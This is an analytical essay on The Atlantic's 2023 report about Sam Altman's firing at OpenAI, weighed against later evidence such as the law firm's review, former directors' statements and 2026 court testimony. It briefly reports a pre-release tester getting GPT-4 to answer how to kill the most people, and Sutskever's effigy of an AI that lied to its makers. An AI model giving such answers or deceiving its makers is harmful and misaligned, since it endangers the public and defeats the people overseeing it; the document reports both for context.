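# "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI": The Atlantic's November 2023 Report and the Later Evidence

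## The article, the crisis it explained, and its sources

*Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, appeared in The Atlantic on November 19, 2023. Two days earlier, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had fired chief executive Sam Altman and given almost no explanation. Drawing on interviews with ten current and former employees, Hao and Warzel traced the firing to a quarrel between people who wanted to bring AI products to market quickly and people who feared what AI might become. They argued that the success of ChatGPT had made the quarrel unmanageable.

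Since the article appeared, a law firm has reviewed the firing and former directors have discussed it publicly. In 2026, witnesses testified about it under oath in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against Altman and the company. Readers can now use this evidence to check much of the article, which the two journalists wrote in a weekend.

### A charity in control of a company

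Altman, Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and to do it for everyone's benefit, free of the profit motive. The kind of AI research they chose turned out to be extremely expensive, and they could not raise enough as a charity. So in 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit subsidiary, a company that could take investors' money but limited their returns. Hao called this a "strange idea" in *The Saga at OpenAI*, Justin Hendrix's (2023) interview with her for Tech Policy Press. Microsoft became the main investor. By late 2023 OpenAI ran its models only in Microsoft's data centers, and Microsoft held an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology.

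The nonprofit board kept control of the subsidiary despite this investment. It owed its duty to the charity's mission rather than to shareholders, and it could dismiss the chief executive. The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Brockman (the board's chair and the company's president) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at a Georgetown University research center on security and technology.

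The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI* that charities of this type usually need a board on which most members are not employees, whereas OpenAI required that most members have no financial stake in the company. Altman, who owned no equity, therefore counted toward that majority.

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Three members had left earlier in 2023, which reduced the board from nine to six and the votes needed for a majority from five to four. Sutskever and the three independent directors together had four votes.

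### Five days in November

- Friday, November 17: About noon in California, Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel. He expected to meet Sutskever alone and found the three independent directors there as well, The Japan Times (2023) reported. They fired him. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive. It also took the chairmanship from Brockman, who resigned from the company within hours. Axios' *What we know on Sam Altman's shock exit* (2023), published the next day, found virtually no details from the company on the cause.
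- Saturday, November 18: The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the firing came from a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. He ruled out malfeasance and any problem with the company's safety practices, according to an Axios report that the blogger Michael Tsai (2023) reproduced. Investors were already pressing for Altman's return.
- Sunday, November 19: Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The Atlantic published the article. The talks failed, and the board chose Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati.
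- Monday, November 20: At about 3 a.m. Eastern time Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. Five hours later, by the chronology that the journalist Max Read put together, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The Atlantic updated the article at 8:15 a.m. At around the same time employees released a letter demanding that the board resign; Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 signatures, and the total later reached 745 out of about 770 staff.
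- Tuesday and Wednesday, November 21 and 22: The two sides settled. Altman came back as chief executive, and Brockman returned too, though neither got his board seat back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined D'Angelo on it, and Fortune (2023) described the two newcomers as friendlier to investors. The new board agreed to an investigation of what had happened.

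When Hao and Warzel first published, the public record on the cause consisted of the board's one phrase about candor, Lightcap's memo, and many leaks. They did not know how the standoff would end. The updated text opens with Altman's move to Microsoft, so The Atlantic must have added at least that much on Monday morning. By then Shear had also written on Twitter that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and that its reasoning was completely different.

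### What ten employees could know

Hao and Warzel produced an inside history of OpenAI's past year in 48 hours, unusually fast for two reporters, because Hao had begun long before. She had left The Wall Street Journal to write a book about OpenAI full time, and she already knew people there when the board acted. The employees spoke on condition of anonymity because they feared repercussions for talking to the press about the company's inner workings. Hao and Warzel asked Altman for comment and got no reply. They also cited at least one document, a 2019 email to staff in which Altman wrote of "tribes" within the company.

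The article's ten sources were few compared with OpenAI's staff of about 770, and some had already left. Their anonymity also makes them harder to judge, because readers cannot tell which teams they worked on, when the former employees quit, or how many belonged to either side of the dispute they described. Hao's later work had many more sources. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes a 2025 Atlantic article she adapted from her finished book, for which she drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, including executives.

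Still, ten insiders are enough for some questions. An engineer knows when managers moved a launch date, how many hours the team worked that month, and what the chief scientist said at the holiday party. If several people who were present describe an event the same way, it very probably happened. Employees can also describe the mood of a workplace, but those accounts are more likely to be distorted, because someone who risks their job to call a journalist during a crisis is likely to have strong feelings about it.

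The ten "current and former employees" could probably offer, at best, informed guesswork about why the directors fired Altman. Four people made that decision, and three of them did not work at OpenAI, so only Sutskever could have been among the ten. Nobody outside The Atlantic can rule that out, but Hao's own words make it very unlikely. On November 22 she told Hendrix that she did not know whether Sutskever "was a central player or just the messenger". She would hardly have said this if he had explained his vote to her the week before.

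### The thesis, taken apart

In the article's central sentence Hao and Warzel called the firing "the culmination of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes". That packs together three claims, and each could be true without the next:

1. OpenAI was divided into two factions, one energized by rapid commercialization, the other convinced that AI posed an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent catastrophe of similar scale.
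2. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, widened the division.
3. The firing was the culmination of the struggle between the factions.

In the Tech Policy Press interview, Hao explained how ChatGPT's success pushed two groups at OpenAI in opposite directions. Some people had joined the subsidiary because they liked building products that people use. Others had joined because they trusted the nonprofit to stop the work if necessary. When ChatGPT reached 100 million users, both groups felt vindicated. The product builders saw proof of their work's commercial promise and wanted to launch more. The people worried about catastrophe saw users do unexpected and sometimes abusive things with the chatbot, and concluded that they had been right to want more control and a slower pace. Hao said the split eventually reached the top, with Altman and Brockman, who came from the startup world,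 leaning toward products and Sutskever, who increasingly believed that superintelligence was near, leaning toward caution.

Interviews with staff are the right sort of evidence for showing that the factions existed and how ChatGPT affected them. The claim about the firing needs more evidence, because it concerns what four directors were thinking. Hao and Warzel acknowledged this in the article, writing that the exact reason for the firing remained unknown. When Hendrix asked whether this was still so after Altman's return, Hao said she had "absolutely no idea" why the board fired him and that it was unclear who was behind the leaks to the press. She said that all anyone had was the sequence of events.

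This is in tension with the word "culmination". A few minutes earlier in the same interview, Hao had described cause and effect, with a clash among the leaders on which "the board ended up actioning". The two statements are compatible if the thesis is read loosely to mean that a quarrel grew for a year and the company then split, with well-known members of each camp on opposite sides. But events would have followed the same sequence if the directors had acted for an unrelated reason, such as a loss of trust in Altman personally, at a company that happened to be divided about safety.

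Public statements that weekend left it unclear whether safety was the cause. Sutskever rejected the word "coup" and, as thezvi recorded, said the board had been "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". This fits a dispute over safety, but a board that believed its chief executive was misleading it could say the same. Lightcap and Shear denied that safety was the cause, but neither had voted and both had nervous employees and customers to calm, so their denials are weak evidence too.

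Other reporters had found some of the same things. The New York Times, in a report that Deccan Herald republished, cited three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking who said he was increasingly worried that the technology could be dangerous and that Altman was paying too little attention to the risk. Two of them said he also resented what he saw as his shrinking role at the company, so his motives may have been both principled and personal. This partly supports the article, but the two reports may be less independent than they look, since both used anonymous sources, who may have overlapped. Hao was more careful than some reporters about who had led the move against Altman. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, for instance, passed on accounts that Sutskever had "spearheaded" it.

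### How the two factions traveled

Other writers took up the two-faction account within a day. *A tale of two camps*, by Sara Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted the thesis sentence in full and took its headline from the idea, though it noted that the reason for the firing was unclear. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, a short blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2023) named after the article, went further. Willison praised the reporting, mentioned Hao's book research, and said the article strongly supported the theory that the whole affair came from disagreements over speed and commercialization versus safety. The article is evidence that such disagreements existed, but Hao and Warzel had said they did not know whether these motivated the directors.

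The Columbia Journalism Review, which had the advantage of writing later, on November 30, handled the distinction better. It attributed to Hao and Warzel the claim that ChatGPT had deepened the company's divisions, and treated the cause of the firing as a separate, open question. One proposed explanation was a rumored research advance called Q*, which several sources soon played down. Another was a personal conflict between Altman and Toner. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy* (2023) built a story on a single colorful anecdote from the article.

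### Who gets a say

Hao and Warzel ended with an argument that does not depend on the directors' motives. In a passage that The Week's *How OpenAI went from an altruistic nonprofit to typical Big Tech startup* quoted, they wrote that the weekend had shown "just how few people have a say" in such a consequential technology. They saw its future being settled in a fight between "wealthy techno-optimists, zealous doomers and multibillion-dollar companies". Hao repeated the point to Hendrix after Altman's return and said that it held whether or not he stayed. In her account, a handful of directors had been able to change the course of AI development, a somewhat wider circle of investors had then stepped in, and all of them had talked in private while nearly everyone else watched.

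More than 700 employees signed the letter and got what they asked for, which could be called a sort of vote, but the public had no part in it. The employees were insiders too, at a company with a share sale pending at a valuation of $86 billion.

Hao concluded from this that lawmakers should hear from workers, civil society and small businesses, and should require more openness from AI companies. She thought they already relied too heavily on those companies for advice, and she saw signs of OpenAI's influence in the existential-risk provisions of President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the month before. The settlement at OpenAI did not reassure her. She told Hendrix that Altman was "re-entrenching his power" through the new board while the employees most opposed to his commercial direction still worked there, and she expected the conflict to lead to another crisis.

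## What employees said about the year after ChatGPT, and how it has held up

Hao kept interviewing OpenAI people after the crisis, and in May 2025 she published a book on the company, *Empire of AI*. The book draws on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article about it in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Those people include 90-odd OpenAI insiders, about nine times as many as she and Warzel spoke to for their November 2023 article, so the book is probably more reliable where the two differ.

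*Empire of AI* is not an independent check on the Atlantic article, because Hao worked on both and may well have gone back to some of the same ten people. She said in an interview in Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025) that OpenAI discussed cooperating with her for almost six months and then pulled out. On some points, employees who have since spoken under their own names are a better test.

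### A launch from which OpenAI expected little

Hao and Warzel's account of the year starts in the autumn of 2022, with rumors inside OpenAI that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Executives and researchers who broke away from OpenAI had founded Anthropic, as *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) recounts. Hao and Warzel reported that the rumors led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner.

Willison described a similar motive in February 2023, months before the crisis, when he summarized a press report as saying that OpenAI had released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. The dispute over Altman's job had not yet begun, so the reporters' sources had no reason to slant their account toward either side. But Willison does not name a rival, so the claim about Anthropic still depends on Hao and Warzel's sources.

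OpenAI called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview". The phrase became a joke at the company, and staff put it on laptop stickers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), Hao and Warzel wrote that many employees who were not directly involved, including those in safety functions, did not realize it had launched.

Named employees have since confirmed that they expected little from ChatGPT. Business Insider reported that Brockman used the same phrase on the first anniversary of the launch, and wrote that the team had thought the real excitement would come with GPT-4, the stronger model OpenAI released in March 2023. In an article reproduced as Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), Liam Fedus, a senior researcher, recalled that the first ChatGPT "couldn't even do arithmetic". Willison (2025) quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, recalling that he had expected it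 to gain a following but nowhere near mainstream popularity.

It is harder to know what to make of the safety staff who noticed nothing. Hao and Warzel's sentence concerns people who were not working on the launch, and in any sizable company such people miss things. It would be much more serious if OpenAI had skipped someone whose approval it needed, and the passage does not go that far. (Toner later said that nobody told the board in advance, which is a separate complaint.)

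The betting pool has the thinnest sourcing of these details. One employee told Hao and Warzel that colleagues had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman then announced that it had reached a million users within five days. In *Empire of AI*, Hao reportedly describes 100,000 as the number of users OpenAI had provided servers for. The employee may have mixed up two memories, or both versions may be true, since engineers might well plan for the highest number people thought possible. Either way, OpenAI underestimated demand by a factor of ten. Techyes supports this, reporting that users in Japan crashed the site within hours, while the researchers in San Francisco slept.

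Hao mentioned 100 million users to Hendrix, a figure that had circulated since early 2023 and came from SimilarWeb, which estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. Two people with knowledge of the real figures had told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months, and Willison thought that number was much more reliable. The difference hardly affects the article's argument, because 30 million was also far more than OpenAI had prepared for.

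### Overload, abuse and GPT-4

People at OpenAI assumed the first surge in use would settle, but it kept growing, and the company took computing power from research to keep the chatbot running. Christina Kim, a researcher, remembered the dashboards in those weeks as "always red".

Hao and Warzel reported that the systems for monitoring abuse failed under the traffic. Fraud became a problem, so OpenAI reassigned some of its already small trust-and-safety staff, who handle harmful or dishonest use of a product, from other kinds of abuse to fraud. Some employees struggled with their mental health, they wrote, and communication was so poor that people learned a colleague had been fired by noticing that the name was gone from Slack, the company's messaging system. Kim's memory supports the general account of overload. The rest still depends on anonymous employees, though they were describing things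 they would have seen themselves at work.

These trust-and-safety workers do not fit easily into either of the article's two factions. Someone who works on fake accounts need not have a view about human extinction, and the people selling the product also want fraud stopped. Hao and Warzel distinguished the trust-and-safety staff from the alignment team, which worked on techniques to make models follow instructions and avoid toxic or invented answers. Many members of the alignment team were uneasy about how quickly OpenAI had launched GPT-4 and built it into other products, and believed their own safety work had been insufficient. Only some, "a growing contingent", feared existential risk. These details suggest that the company was less cleanly divided than the article's phrase "two ideological extremes" implies.

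OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. That was a long time by the standards of the software industry, but it may still have been too short. Labenz, an outsider who tested the model for OpenAI before its release, recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that he supported the launch because he thought the good would dramatically outweigh the bad. He also told the company that it did not have the model anywhere close to under control. Late in the project, OpenAI gave the testers a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but the model failed to refuse when Labenz asked how to kill the most people possible.

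His experience makes the alignment team's reported worry more believable. It also shows that someone could think the safety work was badly incomplete and still want the product released, a view that doesn't obviously fit the picture of two factions.

### Sutskever before and after ChatGPT

The article reports that Sutskever led employees in chanting "feel the AGI" at the company's holiday party in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

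The chant is odd evidence for a split over danger, because it expressed a hope that employees who wanted to ship products could shout as happily as anyone. Hao told Hendrix that Sutskever often spoke of a "human-loving" superintelligence that people would love in return, and that the slogan grew out of this hope.

The effigy is different because it was plainly about AI going wrong. Two people familiar with the event told The Atlantic that Sutskever had commissioned a wooden figure from a local artist to represent an "unaligned" AI, one that does not pursue what its makers intend, and had burned it at a leadership offsite. Business Insider's November 2023 retelling placed the offsite "earlier this year".

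*Empire of AI* describes two burnings, at two retreats, as both Deck and Creative Collaboration note. Hao also explains the ritual more fully there. The figure stood for an AGI that OpenAI had built and believed to be good and aligned, only to discover that it was lying. Sutskever told the group that OpenAI's duty was to destroy it. The book reportedly dates one burning to September 2022. This doesn't necessarily correct the article, since the two people may have been describing the later retreat.

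The earlier date matters for the larger argument because if Sutskever burned a deceitful AI in effigy two months before ChatGPT came out, ChatGPT cannot have been what first made him afraid. Even earlier, according to Futurism's *Hunker Down*, he had claimed that some AI models might be "slightly conscious".

People who worked with him told Hao, however, that his preoccupation with AGI had taken on a new tone by the summer of 2023. That year he told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", a remark that Fortune (2025) quoted from an excerpt of the book. One researcher described the exchange to Hao, and two others who were present confirmed that he had mentioned a bunker, so the remark is better sourced than most of the 2023 anecdotes.

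Hao's explanation to Hendrix is consistent with all of this. She said that Sutskever had been intense since his student days, when he reportedly did one-handed handstand push-ups over a good research idea, and that the elation around ChatGPT had amplified his existing tendencies. The dates fit this explanation better than the stronger claim that the chatbot turned him against rapid commercialization.

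In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on the risks that worried Sutskever. He led the superalignment team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, and its job was to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. This was a large commitment to the company's more cautious side, at least on paper, and it came only four months before the board fired Altman.

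### An old division and a changed workforce

People at OpenAI had distrusted one another long before ChatGPT. Hao's *Empire of AI* goes back to the 2019 deal with Microsoft. After the deal, some members of a team led by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, concluded that Microsoft had received more access to the technology than Altman had described to them, 中国企业家杂志 reports. Their complaint was as much about Altman's candor as about safety-minded researchers losing control of their work. Hao told Hendrix that there had always been drama at OpenAI and that ChatGPT pushed it to a tipping point.

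In the book she calls the two camps "boomers" and "doomers", terms that *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* takes up. These names shift the emphasis a little. In 2023 she and Warzel contrasted eagerness to sell products with fear of catastrophe, while the people she describes in the 2025 interview differ over what AGI will bring. Some talked with "wide-eyed wonder" about a perfect world after AGI, and others had voices that shook when they said it could destroy humanity. Both groups believed that AGI was coming and would change everything. Altman led the commercial side but did not officially dispute the danger. In 2023 he signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

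ChatGPT's clearest effect may have been on who worked at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that hundreds of people joined after the launch, many of them from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier employees had tended to come from AI research or safety circles. Hiring like this can make a company more commercial even if none of its researchers change their minds. Some of the new employees arrived after Sam Altman's firing, so the exact balance between the two groups in November 2023 is uncertain.

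### The employees' letter

About 97 percent of the staff eventually signed the letter of November 20. In passages quoted by Fortune, they told the directors that firing Altman had "undermined our mission and our company" and that the board lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. This near-unanimity within three days seems hard to reconcile with Hao and Warzel's account of two extremes pulling OpenAI apart for a year.

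Many employees surely wanted Altman back. The writer Gwern's bibliography on OpenAI lists a report that they celebrated his return with a party. But loyalty doesn't explain two of the signatures well. Murati was the first to sign, according to Hao's book, even though she had earlier taken complaints about Altman's management to the board. Sutskever, who had told Altman that he was fired, also signed.

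Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Within days of the firing, the press reported that it had put their pending share sale in jeopardy. After Altman returned, OpenAI gave staff an extra month to opt in. The deal closed in early 2024 at a valuation of about $80 billion, nearly three times what the company had been worth less than ten months before. For many employees, this must have been the largest sum they had ever had at stake. That was a strong incentive, but someone who stood to gain from Altman's return could also have sincerely believed the board had blundered.

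Pressure from colleagues is a plausible reason for signing, but it is harder to document. Murati and other executives had already given the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, or else the executive team would quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the journalist Keach Hagey. After that, and with hundreds of names on the letter, not signing took some nerve. These circumstances alone don't establish whether anybody signed because of pressure.

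Fear that OpenAI would collapse seems to explain the signatures best, including Sutskever's. He wrote that morning that he had never intended to harm the company and would do everything he could to reunite it. The board had given staff almost no explanation. If everyone had moved to Microsoft, the work would have continued inside one of the world's largest corporations with no charity controlling it, which was arguably the worst available result for a worried safety researcher. The employees weren't keen on the move they were threatening to make either, and Gwern's list includes the headline "OpenAI Employees Really, Really Did Not Want to Go Work for Microsoft".

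The same person could easily have had several of these motives. Employees could have any of them, and sign the letter, without agreeing about how fast to release AI. The signers accused the board of endangering the nonprofit's mission, which both camps claimed to be serving. The signatures are therefore very little help in determining whether the factions existed. They are evidence against the idea that the board acted on behalf of a large cautious group among the staff, because almost no employees sided with the directors when they needed support.

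### The safety researchers leave

Hao had expected another crisis at OpenAI. Over the next year many of the employees most worried about safety quit instead.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Sutskever had barely been visible since the firing, Fortune (2024) noted, and he criticized nobody in his farewell message. Leike, however, said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership for some time about its core priorities, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He wanted the company to put more effort into security, monitoring, preparedness and safety for the next generations of models, according to Windows Central. William Saunders, another former researcher, was unsettled that a company on a path to change the world had priorities "more like a product company" when it released things.

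Their complaint closely matches the one Hao and Warzel had attributed to anonymous members of the alignment team six months earlier. Leike also complained specifically about resources, and Fortune reported that the superalignment team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. After both leaders left, OpenAI dissolved the team, which it had announced less than a year earlier.

Other employees gave different reasons for leaving. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (digidai, 2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, as saying he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on the company's readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 and said his research would have more impact from outside. Kokotajlo estimated that year that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left. His estimate is rough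 because he was counting from outside after quitting in protest, and because the total depends on who is included. Still, the names and public explanations leave little doubt that a substantial group had lost confidence in the company.

The departures are weaker evidence about the year before the firing. People who quit in 2024 had also lived through the firing, Altman's return, and the departure from the board of three of the four directors who had voted against him, and any of these could have turned a manageable disagreement into a reason to leave. Researchers also leave for ordinary reasons. By digidai's count, for example, at least seven went to Meta's new superintelligence lab in the summer of 2025. But Leike described a disagreement that had gone on for some time, and the ten employees had reported a quarrel over products and safety that was already under way in 2023. Kokotajlo's complaint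 was about whether he could trust the people in charge, which is closer to the board's stated reason for firing Altman.

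## What the parties and the law firm's review said about the cause

The people best placed to know why the board fired Altman have discussed it publicly several times, mostly in terms of trust. Little of what they said resembles the "culmination" of an ideological struggle that Hao and Warzel described. But distrust can have many causes, including disagreements about safety, and for months nobody who had voted gave an example of what had caused theirs.

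### The first weekend

In OpenAI's (2023) November 17 announcement, the directors wrote that Altman's lack of candor was hindering the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities". They invoked the mission of making AGI benefit everyone, but did not mention the speed of product launches or any danger from the technology. They chose Murati to take over, noting that she already led the company's research, product and safety work. The executive in charge of products was a strange choice, even as a temporary replacement, if the directors wanted to take OpenAI away from the people selling products.

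Sutskever told staff at an all-hands meeting that Altman's removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Platformer reported that some employees took this as a hint that Altman had been moving too fast. They may have been right, but Sutskever was quoting OpenAI's mission statement almost word for word.

Lightcap's November 18 memo to staff, printed in full in Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023), sounds more certain than he could have been. He wrote that "we can say definitively" what had not caused the firing, but also that the news "took us all by surprise" and that managers were still trying to understand the board's reasons. He was therefore passing on what the directors had told him within the past day. He ruled out the company's safety practices as a cause, but he could still have called the result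 a breakdown in communication if Altman had told the directors something false about a safety review.

In the post denying that a "specific" disagreement on safety was the cause, Shear (2023) wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before he took the job. Some readers argued that he would have left out "specific" if safety had played no part, but one word is weak evidence, especially as the rest of his denial was unqualified. His next sentence is more informative. He said he would not have accepted the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models". If that is true, the directors who had just fired Altman were willing to let his successor go on selling the same products, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they fired him over commercialization.

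The employees' letter, reprinted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, accused the directors of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The alleged remark sounds ideological, but it concerns what the directors would accept once the crisis had begun and doesn't explain why they started it. When she left the board, Toner said the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", a line quoted in Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*.

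### What WilmerHale found

Shear had planned to hire an independent investigator to "generate a full report", but the inquiry took place under the new board. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. According to the summary OpenAI published on March 8, 2024, the firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with executives and the old board's members and advisers.

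The lawyers found that a "breakdown in trust" between the board and Altman caused the firing. They ruled out worries about OpenAI's finances, about what it had told investors and customers, about whether its products were safe and secure, and about "the pace of development". According to the review, the directors believed that removing Altman would ease "internal management challenges" and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. They acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. The lawyers concluded that the board had the discretion to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

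The law firm's finding about pace contradicts the strongest reading of the Atlantic article more directly than anything Lightcap or Shear wrote. The two factions argued about speed, but the firm, which had interviewed former directors, reported that speed was not why the directors acted.

Directors with broad discretion can dismiss a chief executive even when they are not obliged to, so the phrase "did not mandate removal" does not show that the board was wrong to fire Altman. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took it to mean that the board should not have fired him. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* reads the phrase more narrowly, saying that "mandate" probably means "legally mandate". On that reading, the lawyers left open whether Altman had misled anyone and whether firing him was wise.

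They also concluded that the board's November 17 statement accurately described its reasons. So they accepted that the directors had acted because they thought Altman was not candid, which is different from finding that he was not. Gerut noted that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. That explanation is the most important missing evidence for checking Hao and Warzel's thesis.

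Taylor also said in the announcement that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The board included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier. He may have changed his mind, or decided that OpenAI could not survive a second attempt to remove Altman. Still, it is hard to picture him as a committed member of a faction that saw Altman's leadership as a danger to humanity.

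### A review without a written report

OpenAI published nothing from the inquiry beyond that summary. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported, citing people involved in the investigation, that this was because nobody had written a report. The lawyers had briefed Taylor and Summers orally, and a person close to the inquiry said this was partly on the advice of the two men's personal attorneys. Taylor told the magazine that, given the briefings, there had been "no need for a formal written report".

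Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter, whom the magazine did not name, called this "an absolute, outright lie". Altman had described only what he believed, so he may have been mistaken rather than lying. But the disagreement affects how much readers can rely on the review. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* counts at least five directors who had presumably read the WilmerHale report and still backed Altman, and treats their support as evidence against some of Toner's allegations. If there was no report to read and the newer directors were not briefed, their support is only weak evidence against those allegations.

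Six people close to the inquiry told The New Yorker that it seemed designed to limit transparency. One employee said the investigators cared about the "board drama" and "not the history of his integrity", and others held back because they doubted they would stay anonymous. The magazine also published a text from Altman to Nadella, sent during the November negotiations, that proposed a new board and suggested that "bret [Taylor] handles the investigation". The departing directors had asked Taylor to serve, but the subject of an inquiry should not suggest who runs it. Some of the lawyers defended their work as independent and comprehensive, and Taylor called it thorough.

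Most of these criticisms are about whether the review was too lenient on Altman. They cast less doubt on its account of the directors' motives, because Toner and McCauley took part in the review and, when they later made their own case, did not say they had fired Altman to slow OpenAI down. OpenAI had an interest in saying that safety was not the issue, so the summary would deserve much less confidence if Toner and McCauley's account did not agree with it.

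### Toner and McCauley make their case

In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, an Economist essay published on May 26, Toner and McCauley (2024) argued that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments should regulate AI companies. They wrote that Altman's long-standing behavior had undermined the board's oversight of "key decisions and internal safety protocols". They also accused him of fostering a "toxic culture of lying", a phrase The Decoder quoted.

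Their argument about profit is closer to Hao and Warzel's account than anything else the directors said in these statements. But it is mainly a lesson about OpenAI's structure, and the behavior they complained about was Altman's.

Toner gave examples in a podcast interview released two days later. The best known was that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Fortune, 2024). Altman did not deny it, but replied that nobody had expected much of the launch, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had discussed release plans with the board. This is a reasonable defense of a single omission, since OpenAI's own researchers also expected little. The writer Gary Marcus answered in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the earlier version was a tool for programmers,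 but the board should have known about a chatbot for the public.

Toner's second example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that Altman legally owned. She said he had not told the board that he owned it, while "constantly" presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI had said in February 2024 that it put the fund in his name because that was the quickest way to start, that this was meant to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment in the fund. Altman gave up ownership that spring. Even if OpenAI's explanation is entirely true, the board had good reason to want to know about his ownership, because its rules depended on financial independence.

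Toner also said, without giving details, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the company's few formal safety processes. She said this made it basically impossible for directors to tell how well the processes were working.

In her last example, Toner said Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board after she published a paper he considered critical of OpenAI. The New York Times had reported that he told them McCauley wanted Toner gone, which McCauley called "absolutely false". Toner said this happened in late October 2023, when directors were already seriously discussing firing him, so it could have confirmed their distrust but did not cause it.

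Altman said that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. Toner had already said that he always had an innocuous explanation for each incident, but that after years of this all four directors who fired him had decided that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Her argument rests on the pattern, which is hard for outsiders to check because whether they see one depends on whether they excuse each incident separately or already distrust Altman. As of May 2024, she had published no documents that could help them judge.

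### The new board replies

Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist on May 30 that they did not accept the former directors' claims. They wrote that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" required replacing Altman. They also wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" (quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, 2024). They defended the ChatGPT launch much as Altman had.

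Marcus called the reply an attack on a straw man. The old board had said that Altman was not candid, and had never said that an immediate safety problem forced it to act. Taylor and Summers did not discuss candor or mention WilmerHale's finding of a breakdown in trust. Marcus's criticism is mostly fair. Their praise of Altman is also beside the point, because how he treated them in 2024 reveals little about how he treated Toner in 2022. A chief executive who has just survived a firing has every reason to be open with the directors who replaced his critics.

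But Marcus's defense is slightly oversimplified, because Toner and McCauley had raised safety protocols before Taylor and Summers did. Taylor and Summers' mistake was to treat a complaint about false information as one about unsafe products.

### Safety policy and honesty about safety

WilmerHale's finding that the board was not worried about product safety rules out a disagreement over safety policy as the cause, but it does not rule out a loss of trust in what the chief executive told the board about safety. If a chief executive openly tells the board that he will release a model without a further safety review because he thinks it is harmless, a director who objects is disagreeing with him about safety policy. If he instead tells the board that the review took place when it did not, even a director who would have approved the release without it has a serious complaint, because she can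 no longer rely on what he tells her.

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, answered questions in Musk v. Altman that assumed facts Musk's lawyer expected to prove. These included that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that a board cannot accept such conduct. He was assuming these facts, so whether Altman did this has to be judged from the documents and testimony.

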